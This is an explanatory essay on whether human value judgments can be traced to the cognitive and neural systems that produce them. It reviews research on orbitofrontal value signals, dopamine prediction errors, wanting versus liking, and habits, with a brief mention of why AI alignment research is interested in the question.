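# Can human value judgments be understood through the cognitive systems that produce them?

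## What does it mean to match value judgments to the systems that produce them?

A value judgment is a judgment that something is good, bad, better, worse, right or wrong, whether a person states it or shows it in a choice. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied such judgments through what people say and do. Psychologists and neuroscientists also look for the mechanism behind them, meaning the interacting parts of a system that produce a given behaviour or judgment. Matching a value judgment to its mechanism means finding something in the brain, or in a model of the mind, that varies with the judgment. How much a match proves depends on the kind of judgment, the terms researchers use to describe the mechanism, and what they compared.

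In an imaginary experiment, a screen offers a woman an apple and a biscuit a hundred times, and she picks the apple 73 times. She also rates how much she wants each food. The experimenters time each choice and record her brain activity while she makes it.

### Kinds of value judgment

The pull the woman may feel towards the biscuit when it appears is a felt attraction. Pressing the key for the apple is a choice. If she tells the experimenter that she likes apples better, or rates the apple higher, she states a preference. She makes a moral judgment if she thinks it would be wrong to eat this apple because it belongs to someone else, and she holds a general principle if she thinks nobody should take what belongs to others.

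A person's feelings, choices and stated preferences can conflict within a minute. Someone on a diet can feel drawn to the biscuit, choose the apple and honestly say that she prefers biscuits. The same mechanism need not produce all three responses. A feeling can arise in an instant, while a principle may draw on memory, language and years of argument, so a researcher who has found what drives a key press in an experiment may have learned nothing about the principle.

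The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to some agent and ranks one thing against another. "Biscuits are good" is not a preference in this sense because it ranks nothing. "It is better that nobody steals" does rank things, but it goes beyond a preference if the speaker means it as a claim about the world and not about her own tastes. Moral judgments and principles are often impersonal claims of this kind, which an experiment with snacks does not test for.

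In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, without any reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The choice between the apple and the biscuit shows one difficulty with his proposal. Someone who strictly prefers the apple to the biscuit does not also prefer the biscuit to the apple, yet the woman took the biscuit 27 times. Her preference may have changed from trial to trial, she may barely care, or some of the choices may have been slips, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

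### Levels of description

A level of description is the vocabulary used to describe a system, such as goals, algorithms or neurons. The best-known scheme comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who separated three levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) and explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the problem that the device solves and why that problem is the right one. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Addition is the only operation that meets all these conditions. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the device represents its inputs and outputs. A cash register might use decimal digits, start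 from the right and carry. The bottom level is the physical implementation, which could be gears, transistors or a child's brain.

Choosing food has the same layers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone buying breakfast cereal. At the top level, the person is choosing among options based on their perceived costs and benefits. Suppose the function is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by each outcome's probability. A mind could compute and compare those averages. It could also consider only the most likely outcome and choose the option with the highest payoff there, or imagine a few outcomes for each option and average those. Any of these algorithms could run on neurons or silicon.

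The comparison with the cash register works less well at the top level. Shoppers agree on what a bill is for, but no similar list of conditions determines what choosing a snack is for. The purpose might be pleasure, nutrition or keeping a promise to oneself. A scientist who reports that some brain region computes "value" has already taken a position on that purpose without getting it from the recordings.

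Marr came to his view partly because his own work had disappointed him. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a memory device for motor skills. He later wrote that even if the theory was correct, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. He made the same complaint about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding one would show that it exists, but not why it exists or how other cells could give rise to it. The same would be true of a neuron that fired only when the woman wanted the apple. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

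He still considered neurons relevant. The afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb has mainly a physical explanation. But an explanation of the neural switching behind the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, would also have to mention that the drawing has two plausible interpretations. Some philosophers of science object to strict divisions between levels. In their view, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises, the levels are simplified descriptions of one integrated mechanism, and a good explanation shows how its organised parts produce the function. The two camps disagree about how independent the levels are, but neither supports inferring a goal directly from a neuron's firing.

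### How researchers observe and change the system

Single-neuron recording measures the electrical firing of one cell with a fine electrode. It requires surgery, so most of this work is on animals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. It needs no surgery and covers the whole brain, but it combines the signals of very many cells and lags behind their activity by seconds. Studies of value using either method often focus on the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, adjoining regions at the front underside and lower midline of the brain.

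Other methods look at what happens when part of the system changes. Lesion studies examine what a person or animal can no longer do after damage to a region. Stimulation excites or disrupts a region with an electric current or a magnetic field. Drugs and other chemical treatments alter how neurons signal to each other. For example, *Role of Central Serotonin in Anticipation of Rewarding and Punishing Outcomes* describes an experiment that depleted the chemical messenger serotonin in either the orbitofrontal cortex or the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and compares eight mathematical models of the resulting choices.

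In computational modelling of that sort, a modeller writes equations that link what a person sees and has experienced to what she does next, then checks them against her behaviour, without examining any tissue. Many such models give each option a subjective value, a number used to predict the person's choices. The word "subjective" can mislead here. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out that the economic term refers to what an individual chooses, not to the pleasure she consciously feels.

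Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out a common rule, the softmax, for turning such values into choices. With two options it comes to this:

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × D))

D is the apple's value minus the biscuit's, and β measures how closely the person's choices follow value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the higher-valued option. A 0.73 probability of choosing the apple corresponds to a difference of about 1 if β is 1, but to a difference of about 0.5 if β is 2. From this one pair of foods the model can recover only the product βD, so a strong preference that she follows loosely can't be distinguished from a weak one that she follows closely.

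A model with no values in it can also produce the number. Wilson and Collins include one in which the participant ignores the task and presses buttons at random with a fixed bias. If the apple is always on the left and the bias toward the left is 0.73, the model fits the total perfectly. Swapping sides and adding other foods would show that the model is wrong. This matters for neuroscience because researchers often search for brain activity that tracks the hidden values a model computes. If the model misdescribes the choices, they may find activity that closely matches the wrong values.

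### Four kinds of correlation

One approach is to compare options within one person. The experimenters show the woman many foods and test whether some signal is larger for those she values more. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* describes a study of this type, in which epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains took part in an auction and repeatedly reported how much they valued different snacks. Fast electrical activity at many sites, including some in the orbitofrontal cortex, rose with the reported value. A result like this shows where the brain carries information about a person's ranking. But the signal may represent something that goes along with value, such as sweetness or the attention that an appealing snack attracts, rather than value itself. Because so many sites respond, it is also hard to say which of them the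 choice depends on.

Comparing a person's judgments of the same food at different times removes part of that ambiguity. In *Neural Correlates of Appetite and Hunger-Related Evaluative Judgments*, Piech, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people rate how much they wanted dishes from a menu when hungry and again when full. A dish's ingredients don't change between ratings, so a brain signal that follows the change in wanting does not simply reflect sugar or fat. The results suggested that the amygdala represents the food's value and that the orbitofrontal cortex combines a dish's attractiveness with hunger. But hunger alters alertness and mood as well as appetite, so some ambiguity remains.

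Comparisons across people instead test whether those with a stronger signal also tend to choose apples more often. This can help predict which people will make which choices, or identify groups at risk of an illness. It is a poor guide to what happens inside any one person, because a relation across a population can vanish or reverse within each member. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of speed and accuracy. Faster people are generally more accurate, but any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. So even the woman's response times mean something different when compared with her own other trials than when compared with another person's.

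Psychologists call data ergodic when patterns across people match patterns within a person over time. Kievit and colleagues consider this condition too strict for many data sets to meet, and emotion research supports them. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes Fisher and colleagues' analysis of six samples, in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people. The correlation varied much more within individuals, and a small portion of people seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid. Similarly, people with strong brain responses to apples could eat more apples than others do, even if this woman chooses the biscuit on the days when her brain responds most strongly to apples.

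The fourth comparison is between an intervention and its effect. An intervention is a change made to one part of a system to see what else changes. In ordinary imaging studies, experimenters intervene on the task by changing what the person sees or does, and then measure brain activity. Stimulation, lesions and drugs act on the brain itself, so they let researchers investigate whether a signal contributes to a judgment or merely accompanies it.

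The brain area whose activity correlates best with a judgment is not always the one the judgment most depends on. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* compares two areas of monkey cortex, VIP and MSTd, in a perceptual task that did not involve value. The monkeys judged the direction in which they were moving, and their choices correlated substantially more strongly with firing in VIP than in MSTd. But inactivating VIP did not significantly change their performance, while inactivating MSTd with a nearly identical procedure reduced it substantially.

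Interventions also have problems. Other regions may take over from a silenced one, so the lack of an effect does not prove that the region normally plays no part. The effects of stimulating a region can also depend on the task. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, researchers stimulated only sites that were strongly selective for the direction of motion, yet how much a site contributed to judgments of direction depended on its tuning to a feature irrelevant to the task. Studies of human subjects also face practical limits. *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* points out that magnetic stimulation works for regions near the surface, but the dorsal anterior cingulate lies several centimetres down, and that damage from disease varies in shape from patient to patient and often affects neighbouring areas.

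### Why people ask the question

A person's choices and statements often leave their values unclear. The woman's 73 apples could reflect a taste for apples, a diet she resents, or a wish to impress the experimenter, and she may not know which. Some writers hope that understanding the cognitive mechanism behind the behaviour would settle the question.

Part of the interest in this question comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from that field and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. These figures are rough, because the annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values only about three times in four, and the sample came from work that cites four well-known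 papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, which usually takes the form of preferences. Still, a field that relies this heavily on preferences has a practical reason to study what produces them. Gordon Worley, in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), argues that researchers can infer preferences from behaviour only by adding assumptions, and should therefore study the process that generates decisions, which makes human values "now a neuroscience problem".

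## Does the brain have one signal for how much a person values something?

Worley's proposal would be easiest to carry out if the brain produced one number for how much a person values each thing. Many neuroscientists believe something like this happens when people choose. According to the common currency hypothesis, the brain converts unlike goods to a single scale to compare them. The woman with the snacks would compute a value for the apple and another for the biscuit, then take the one with the higher value. In many experiments, activity near the front underside of the brain follows subjective value. It is much less clear whether this activity forms one scale for everything a person cares about. Learning, pleasure and habit seem to depend on other quantities.

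### From choices to brain activity

The search for a value signal starts with behaviour. Suppose the experimenters vary the amounts on offer and find that the woman takes one apple as often as she takes three biscuits. If value grows in proportion to amount, an apple is worth three biscuits to her. They can then price every offer in biscuits, so that two apples come to 6 and four biscuits to 4. For each neuron, or each small patch of brain in a scanner, they fit a line:

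activity = a + b × value

If b differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the activity tracks value, rising as offers improve if b is positive and falling if b is negative. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives an example of a good match: if a monkey treats one unit of grape juice as worth three of apple juice, some of its neurons fire equally for either amount.

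Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, argue that any working measure of value needs a trade-off like this, because nothing outside the chooser fixes how much a scoop of ice cream is worth. But any error in choosing then also affects the measured values. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, monkeys see two juices one after the other, and the order of the offers biases their choices. The order might change how much a juice is worth to the monkey. Or the monkey might value the juices the same in either order but compare them badly, and so end up with less than it could have had. Choices alone can't separate these explanations, but a trustworthy neural measure of the offers' values could. The recordings in that study suggested that the bias came from the comparison. A result like this would help with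 the woman's 27 biscuits, some of which may have been slips, but only if the value signal has been identified correctly.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

Most of this work builds on an experiment reported in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006). Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys two drinks at a time in varying amounts and recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex. In one session with water and Kool-Aid, the monkey's choices implied that it valued its preferred drink 4.1 times as much as the same amount of the other.

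The cells that tracked the choice fell into three groups. Offer value cells followed the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey took it. Chosen value cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey took, and taste cells signalled which juice that was. Suppose the choice is between one drop of grape juice, worth 3, and two drops of apple juice, worth 2 in total. If the monkey takes the grape juice, an offer value cell for apple juice still fires at its level for 2, while a chosen value cell fires at its level for 3. These three variables explained the recordings better than many alternatives the researchers tried, including the sum of the two values and the difference between them.

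The cells' responses also didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. Many other brain areas respond to value only in combination with a sensation or a movement. The orbitofrontal cells seemed to represent the value of the juice itself, and Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that the monkeys were choosing between goods rather than between actions.

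In a follow-up, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) reported that a cell's response to one juice did not depend on which other juice the monkey could have instead. This could explain why the choices of people and animals are mostly transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C usually also prefers A to C. If each good has one value regardless of the alternatives, always choosing the good with the higher value produces transitive choices.

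The cells do adjust to the range of values on offer, however. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the slope of an offer value cell's response is inversely proportional to that range. For example, a cell that can add up to 20 spikes a second would add 5 for each unit of value in a session where offers run from 0 to 4, but only 2 where they run from 0 to 10. An offer worth 4 would then produce 20 extra spikes a second in the first session and 8 in the second. Without correction, this would bias choices toward a juice with a narrow range. But changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so some later step in the circuit must correct for it.

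Because of range adaptation, an observer can't tell the value of an offer from a neuron's firing rate without knowing the range of values the cell has adapted to, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that full adaptation takes at least 10 to 20 trials. So a stronger response to an apple in one experiment than to a holiday in another would not show that the person preferred the apple.

Other laboratories have found similar signals when the goods differ in more than flavour and amount. Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex respond to a drink's delay, its probability and the effort needed to get it, and increasing the delay has the opposite effect on their firing from increasing the amount. In one experiment that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters, and the neurons' firing varied with the value implied by that trade.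 Results like these led the two researchers to propose that the area's primary function is to compute the identity and value of goods, though they allowed that counterexamples might turn up.

More recent recordings have extended the findings, but it is still unclear whether the brain works out an offer's value within the orbitofrontal cortex or before the information gets there. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the same groups of cells in mice, though in mice these cells are tied to locations in space. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Economic Choices under Simultaneous or Sequential Offers*, concluded that monkeys use the same circuit whether they see two juices together or one after the other. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports cells whose activity tracks the subjective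 value of the chosen juice in a part of the brain that handles taste.

### The same regions in people

Human studies mostly use fMRI, and each is small. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 of them, with a total of 3,857 participants and a median of 17 per study. To avoid circular reasoning, they included an experiment only if the participants' preferences were clear from something other than the scans. They excluded studies of physical pain and of drugs. They also excluded analyses confined to a region picked in advance, because those could only have found activity in that region.

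For each point in the brain, Bartra and colleagues calculated the percentage of studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres, then compared it with the percentage expected if the peaks were placed at random. Two areas stood out, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The table gives their count of studies with a peak in each area. The last four rows include only activity that rises with value.

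| Type of result | Studies | Peak in ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Peak in striatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity rises with value | 200 | 112 (56%) | 145 (73%) |
| Activity falls with value | 77 | 12 (16%) | 22 (29%) |
| While weighing a decision | 27 | 22 (81%) | 15 (56%) |
| On receiving an outcome | 140 | 72 (51%) | 97 (69%) |
| Receiving money | 82 | 46 (56%) | 57 (70%) |
| Receiving drinks, smells, music or pictures | 33 | 17 (52%) | 19 (58%) |

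A common currency signal should respond to different goods, both while a person is deciding and when the reward arrives. Bartra and colleagues looked for brain regions that passed five tests: activity that rose with value more often than it fell, a response at the decision, a response at the outcome, a response to money, and a response to other rewards. Only two clusters passed all five, one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and one in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum.

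Levy and Glimcher argued in *The root of all value* (2012) that the brain needs a common measure to choose consistently between goods that have nothing in common. If so, equally valued goods of any kind should produce the same activity somewhere in the brain. They pooled studies of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and its surroundings and found that the locations that responded to different rewards overlapped. Single experiments have tested the idea more directly by having people trade money for food or for a look at an attractive face. Activity in a region towards the back of the same area tracked each person's exchange rate.

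The trading experiments are better evidence than the overlap. The meta-analysis treated each reported peak as a sphere of about 4 cubic centimetres, which contains many millions of neurons, and the two clusters that passed all five tests are each about that size. The map would look the same whether the same neurons responded to money and juice or two neighbouring sets did. A scanner could also miss a signal if neurons whose activity rises with value are mixed with neurons whose activity falls, since their effects may cancel. Single-cell work suggests that the two kinds are about equally common.

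The human and monkey results don't fully agree either. Value signals tend to appear nearer the midline of the brain in scans of people than in single-cell recordings from monkeys, and the two regions have few connections with each other. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest several possible reasons, including the monkeys' long training, poor scanner signals from the central orbitofrontal cortex, and activity near the midline that relates to bodily responses. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* suggests another, that the orbitofrontal cortex represents value on a continuous scale while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex takes part in the choice.

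### Salience, attention and confidence

Winning £50 and losing £50 are both more exciting than winning nothing. A brain region that responded only to how important an event was, often called its salience, would be more active for a large prize than for a small one. In an experiment with only prizes, this activity would look exactly like a value signal. Adding losses makes it possible to distinguish the two, because value falls as a loss grows while salience rises.

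Bartra and colleagues made this comparison. Of 127 studies that compared gains, 126 found activity that rose with value. Of 37 that compared losses, 32 found more activity for larger losses. The two effects overlapped in parts of the striatum and in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, so these regions may respond to salience. In 9 of 11 studies of people waiting to find out whether they would win or lose money, the striatum was more active when they had more to lose.

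The ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not show this pattern, which is some evidence that it represents value. But only ten studies had found activity anywhere in the brain that rose as losses shrank, too few for any location to stand out. The meta-analysis provides a lot of evidence about how the region responds to increasing gains, but very little about how it responds to bad outcomes.

Classifying events by valence, meaning how positive or negative they are, raises a similar difficulty. One tradition in psychology treats good and bad as opposite ends of one scale and arousal as a separate quantity. Another treats positivity and negativity as independent quantities and arousal as their combination. In *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020) analysed brain scans of 26 people who viewed faces, scenes and sentences that were positive,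 negative, ambiguous or neutral. The analysis used all four quantities (valence, arousal, positivity and negativity). Activity in separate parts of the amygdala tracked arousal and negativity, while activity along the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, tracked valence. An analysis based on either tradition alone would have missed some of this. A researcher who tests only for "value" may therefore seem to find it in a region that tracks something narrower.

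Attention can also be mistaken for value. If the woman looks at the apple more when she values it more, activity that depends on where she is looking will rise with the apple's value. The juice experiments partly rule this out by varying which side each juice appears on, but an attractive offer may hold attention on either side.

Confidence is harder to rule out. The woman will be surer of her choice when she takes an apple worth 9 over a biscuit worth 2 than when she takes an apple worth 5 over a biscuit worth 4. The value of the chosen snack and her confidence rise together, so brain activity that tracks one could be mistaken for activity that tracks the other. Adding a choice between snacks worth 9 and 8 helps separate them, because the chosen value is high but her confidence is low. *Automatic integration of confidence in the brain valuation signal* (Lebreton et al., 2015) found that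 activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflects both value and confidence. This suggests that the region represents more than how good something is, though the value signal is still real.

Defenders of the value interpretation reply that no single alternative accounts for all the findings. Salience doesn't easily explain cells whose activity tracks the value of a juice the monkey is about to reject, and confidence doesn't explain why those cells don't respond to the value of the other juice. Weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex also disrupts the comparison of values, so the activity there is more than a by-product. This defence is strongest for the single-cell work in monkeys. The argument from human scans relies more on similar results across many imperfect studies.

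### Could people choose without a common scale?

A deeper objection is that the brain doesn't store economic values at all, even though neural activity correlates with them. Hayden and Niv argued in 2021 that a brain could learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, without keeping a number for each option. If taking the apple turns out well, the tendency to take it again increases. Neurons that reflect this tendency would be more active for apples than for biscuits, so their activity would match the values a researcher had computed from the woman's choices.

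*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) describes an earlier demonstration by Piantadosi and Hayden that a simple rule can produce the same choices as adding up values. The rule is to find the attribute on which the options vary most, choose the option that does better on it, and ignore the rest. Suppose one snack beats another by 6 points on taste and loses by 1 point on price. The rule picks the tastier snack. Adding up the points also picks it, by 5. With two options, two attributes and equal weights, the two methods always agree, because the larger difference decides the sign of the total. A utility model therefore fits the choices perfectly, and brain activity may correlate with the utilities it computes, even though the chooser never added anything up.

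Padoa-Schioppa replied in 2015 that the rule only works when the options share attributes that one can measure and compare. To decide whether taste or price varies more, the chooser already needs some way to compare taste with price. He also pointed out that people and animals constantly choose between goods that differ in kind. This is a good objection to this particular rule, but it doesn't answer Hayden and Niv, because policy learning doesn't require comparing attributes.

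Walasek and Brown think Padoa-Schioppa's reply points to a problem with his own position. They see no reason to assume a common scale for different kinds of goods if those goods are incommensurable. In their view, people compare things only with respect to a "covering value", an aim that matters at the time. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often others cite a researcher's papers) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The panel can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But if research and teaching are incommensurable, there is no fact about whether a 22-point lead in h-index outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching, and no "academic quality" that combines them.

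Someone in this position can settle on one aim, or count how many aims each option serves best. Counting leads to odd results. Suppose a tenant ranks three flats on location, rent and size:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rent | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Size | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size, so the tenant's preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings like these can avoid every such problem while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown think this explains why people in experiments reverse their preferences when an irrelevant option appears.

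They also cite a finding that the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have. They argue that if people had a single scale for pain and money, it should be easy to trade one for the other consistently. This isn't decisive, since having more money can change what a pound is worth to someone. In a thought experiment, they expect that the usual inconsistencies would vanish if the experimenter told people that battery life mattered most in a phone. A utility model that put nearly all its weight on battery life would predict the same thing, so running the experiment would not distinguish the theories.

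Both sides accept that choices are sometimes consistent and sometimes not, but they disagree about which is normal. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai say that people and animals mostly obey transitivity, and that violations appear under carefully designed conditions. Walasek and Brown say that choices look consistent because usually only one aim is relevant in daily life. The juice experiments fit both accounts, because two drinks offered to a thirsty monkey probably serve the same aim. The trades of money for food or for faces are harder for Walasek and Brown to explain, though they can answer that the brain activity reflects how well an option meets the person's current aim. A better test would have people repeatedly choose between goods that serve clearly different aims, such as a treat for oneself and help for a friend, and check whether one signal predicted all the rates at which they traded one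 good for another.

There is good evidence that the brain has value signals within a task, and some evidence that they extend across several kinds of reward. This does not imply that a person trades honesty against comfort at a fixed rate that a brain scan could detect.

### What dopamine neurons signal

Most of the experiments so far concern how much an option is worth at the moment of choice. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, became central to the subject through research on learning, where the important quantity is the reward prediction error. This is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected:

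δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total future reward expected from the situation the animal was in, and V(s′) is the total expected from the situation it is in now. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal learns by moving V(s) a small step in the direction of δ.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1, and the trial ends. Halfway through learning, the value of the tone might be 0.5. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the juice is better than expected, and with a step size of 0.2 the value of the tone rises to 0.6. After many trials it reaches 1, and the juice produces δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. But the monkey does not expect the tone, so with γ = 0.9 the tone produces δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If no juice follows the tone, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

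Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys show this pattern. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the signal and didn't respond to the juice. When expected juice failed to come, firing dipped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague connected the recordings to the equation in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). The equation predicts the timing, direction and size of the response, and few correlations between brain activity and a formula match in so many respects. But Matsumoto and Hikosaka reported in 2009 that some dopamine neurons respond to an unpleasant puff of air as well as to a reward, which doesn't fit the equation and looks more like salience.

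A prediction error measures how much a reward differs from what someone expected, not how much they value it. The woman may love apples and eat one every afternoon, but δ will be zero if each is as good as she expected. A mediocre biscuit will produce a large positive error if she was expecting nothing. Ranking the two by her dopamine response would wrongly suggest that she prefers the biscuit.

The two quantities are easy to confuse in an experiment. When rewards are unpredictable, a larger reward is both more valuable and more surprising, so brain activity when a person receives it may reflect either. Bartra and colleagues considered sorting outcomes by whether they were better or worse than expected, but decided against it because many of the studies would have required extensive further assumptions about what participants expected. Their results from the moment of decision are therefore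 easier to interpret as value than those from the moment of reward.

### Wanting and liking

Many researchers once thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. Kent Berridge and his colleagues tested this by measuring pleasure separately from pursuit, using the faces rats make when they taste something. Rats lick their lips at a sweet solution and gape at a bitter one, and human infants do much the same. The experimenter puts the solution into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to work for it or even want it.

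Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without artificial feeding, yet their faces showed the normal reactions to sweet and bitter tastes. Mice with extra dopamine from a genetic mutation ran more readily towards a sweet reward but showed no more sign of enjoying it. By contrast, opioid drugs injected into small areas of the ventral striatum increased rats' positive reactions to sugar.

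Berridge calls the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the reaction to receiving it "liking", in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. The rats' facial reactions are a proxy for pleasure. They change with hunger and learned aversions, which counts against the objection that they are a simple mouth reflex to sugar. Even on a cautious reading, the experiments show that an animal's motivation to pursue a food can change while its response to the taste stays the same.

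This limits what a subjective value signal in people can show. Because subjective value is estimated from choices, activity that tracks it is closer to wanting than to liking. If the woman takes a biscuit she doesn't enjoy, the model gives the biscuit a high value, and a neural signal that matches the model is also high. According to Robinson and Berridge, addiction may work like this, with the desire for a drug growing as the pleasure fades.

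### Reflexes, habits and goals

Even wanting doesn't come from a single process. Psychologists commonly distinguish three controllers, meaning systems that can each produce an action.

The Pavlovian controller produces built-in responses, such as approaching a sign of food. These responses can persist even when they do harm. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in front of a food cup that moved away when they walked towards it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks evidently wanted the food, but they couldn't stop chasing the cup.

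The habitual controller repeats actions that have been rewarded. In the usual models, it stores a value for each action, learned over time from prediction errors, but not what the reward was. The goal-directed controller works out what an action will lead to and how much that outcome is worth now. It is slower and needs more knowledge, but it can respond immediately when circumstances change.

A habit and a goal-directed action can look identical from the outside. Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues separated them with a devaluation test. They trained rats to press a lever for food, then gave them the food away from the lever, followed by a drug that made them ill, so that the food became unattractive. Later the rats could press the lever again, but it produced no food. A rat that had pressed because it wanted the food should now press less, while a rat acting from habit should carry on,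 because the stored value of pressing had not changed. The test withheld the food because tasting it would produce a new prediction error and start to change the habit. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats with long training kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

The same shift has been harder to show in people. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits through extra training had failed. Everyday habits may take longer to form than an experiment can last, or people may be more attentive in a laboratory.

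The controllers are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. In 2013 Robinson and Berridge trained rats to associate a lever with a disgustingly salty solution, until the rats shrank from the lever when it appeared. They then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the solution while salt-deficient. On a purely stored-value account, the lever should still have repelled them. A Pavlovian response can evidently change with the body's current needs, without any new experience of the reward.

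The devaluation test helps narrow down what the orbitofrontal value signals are for. In this test, a monkey eats its fill of one food and then normally chooses a different one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe experiments in which damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex greatly weakened this effect, while damage to several neighbouring areas did not. They take this as evidence that the central orbitofrontal cortex computes subjective value. But monkeys with this damage kept their basic food preferences, so another part of the brain must also be able to rank foods.

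## Are a person's values the brain's reward signal, or something built from it?

The experiments described so far deal mostly with food, drink and money. Values such as honesty are harder to connect to a signal in the brain, because acting on them often feels bad. Suppose the woman from the snack experiment knocks over a friend's vase, and the friend blames the cat. The woman dreads confessing but does it anyway. The conversation goes as badly as she feared, and she feels no pride afterwards. She would still do it again, and when the friend asks why she confessed, she says she values honesty.

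If her values are a signal in her brain, the signal must have favoured owning up despite the discomfort. Perhaps it did, because her guilt about staying silent would have been worse. Or perhaps she learned to be honest from rewards long ago, and rewards now have little influence on her choice. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed theories of both kinds. Many of these theories rely on valence, usually defined as the positive or negative quality of a mental state, but the word doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

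### Valence as a representation of value

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Valence and Value* (2018) that valence is a component of every pain, pleasure, emotion, mood and felt desire. He thinks valence represents things as good or bad, and rejects the view that it is simply a quality of experience that represents nothing. On his view, valence can represent things this way even in a creature that has no concept of goodness. He compares this to the sense of number in animals. An animal can see that there are about thirty dots on a screen, and tell them from forty, without having the concept "thirty".

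On this theory, the woman's dread represents the conversation as bad, and her unease about the lie represents the lie as bad. She admits the lie because it seems worse than the conversation. If valence were only a quality of experience, she would be comparing how unpleasant her two feelings are, and her friend would matter only as a cause of those feelings.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues more specifically that valence represents adaptive value, meaning whether something has tended to help or harm an organism's survival and reproduction. Evolution has fixed the value of some things, such as eating when hungry or being admired by one's community. Other things acquire value through learning, as when someone is sick after a chicken salad and can't face chicken for weeks. Carruthers argues that brains use valence in choosing and learning because it carries this information, and that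 on the leading theories of mental representation, this is enough for valence to represent adaptive value.

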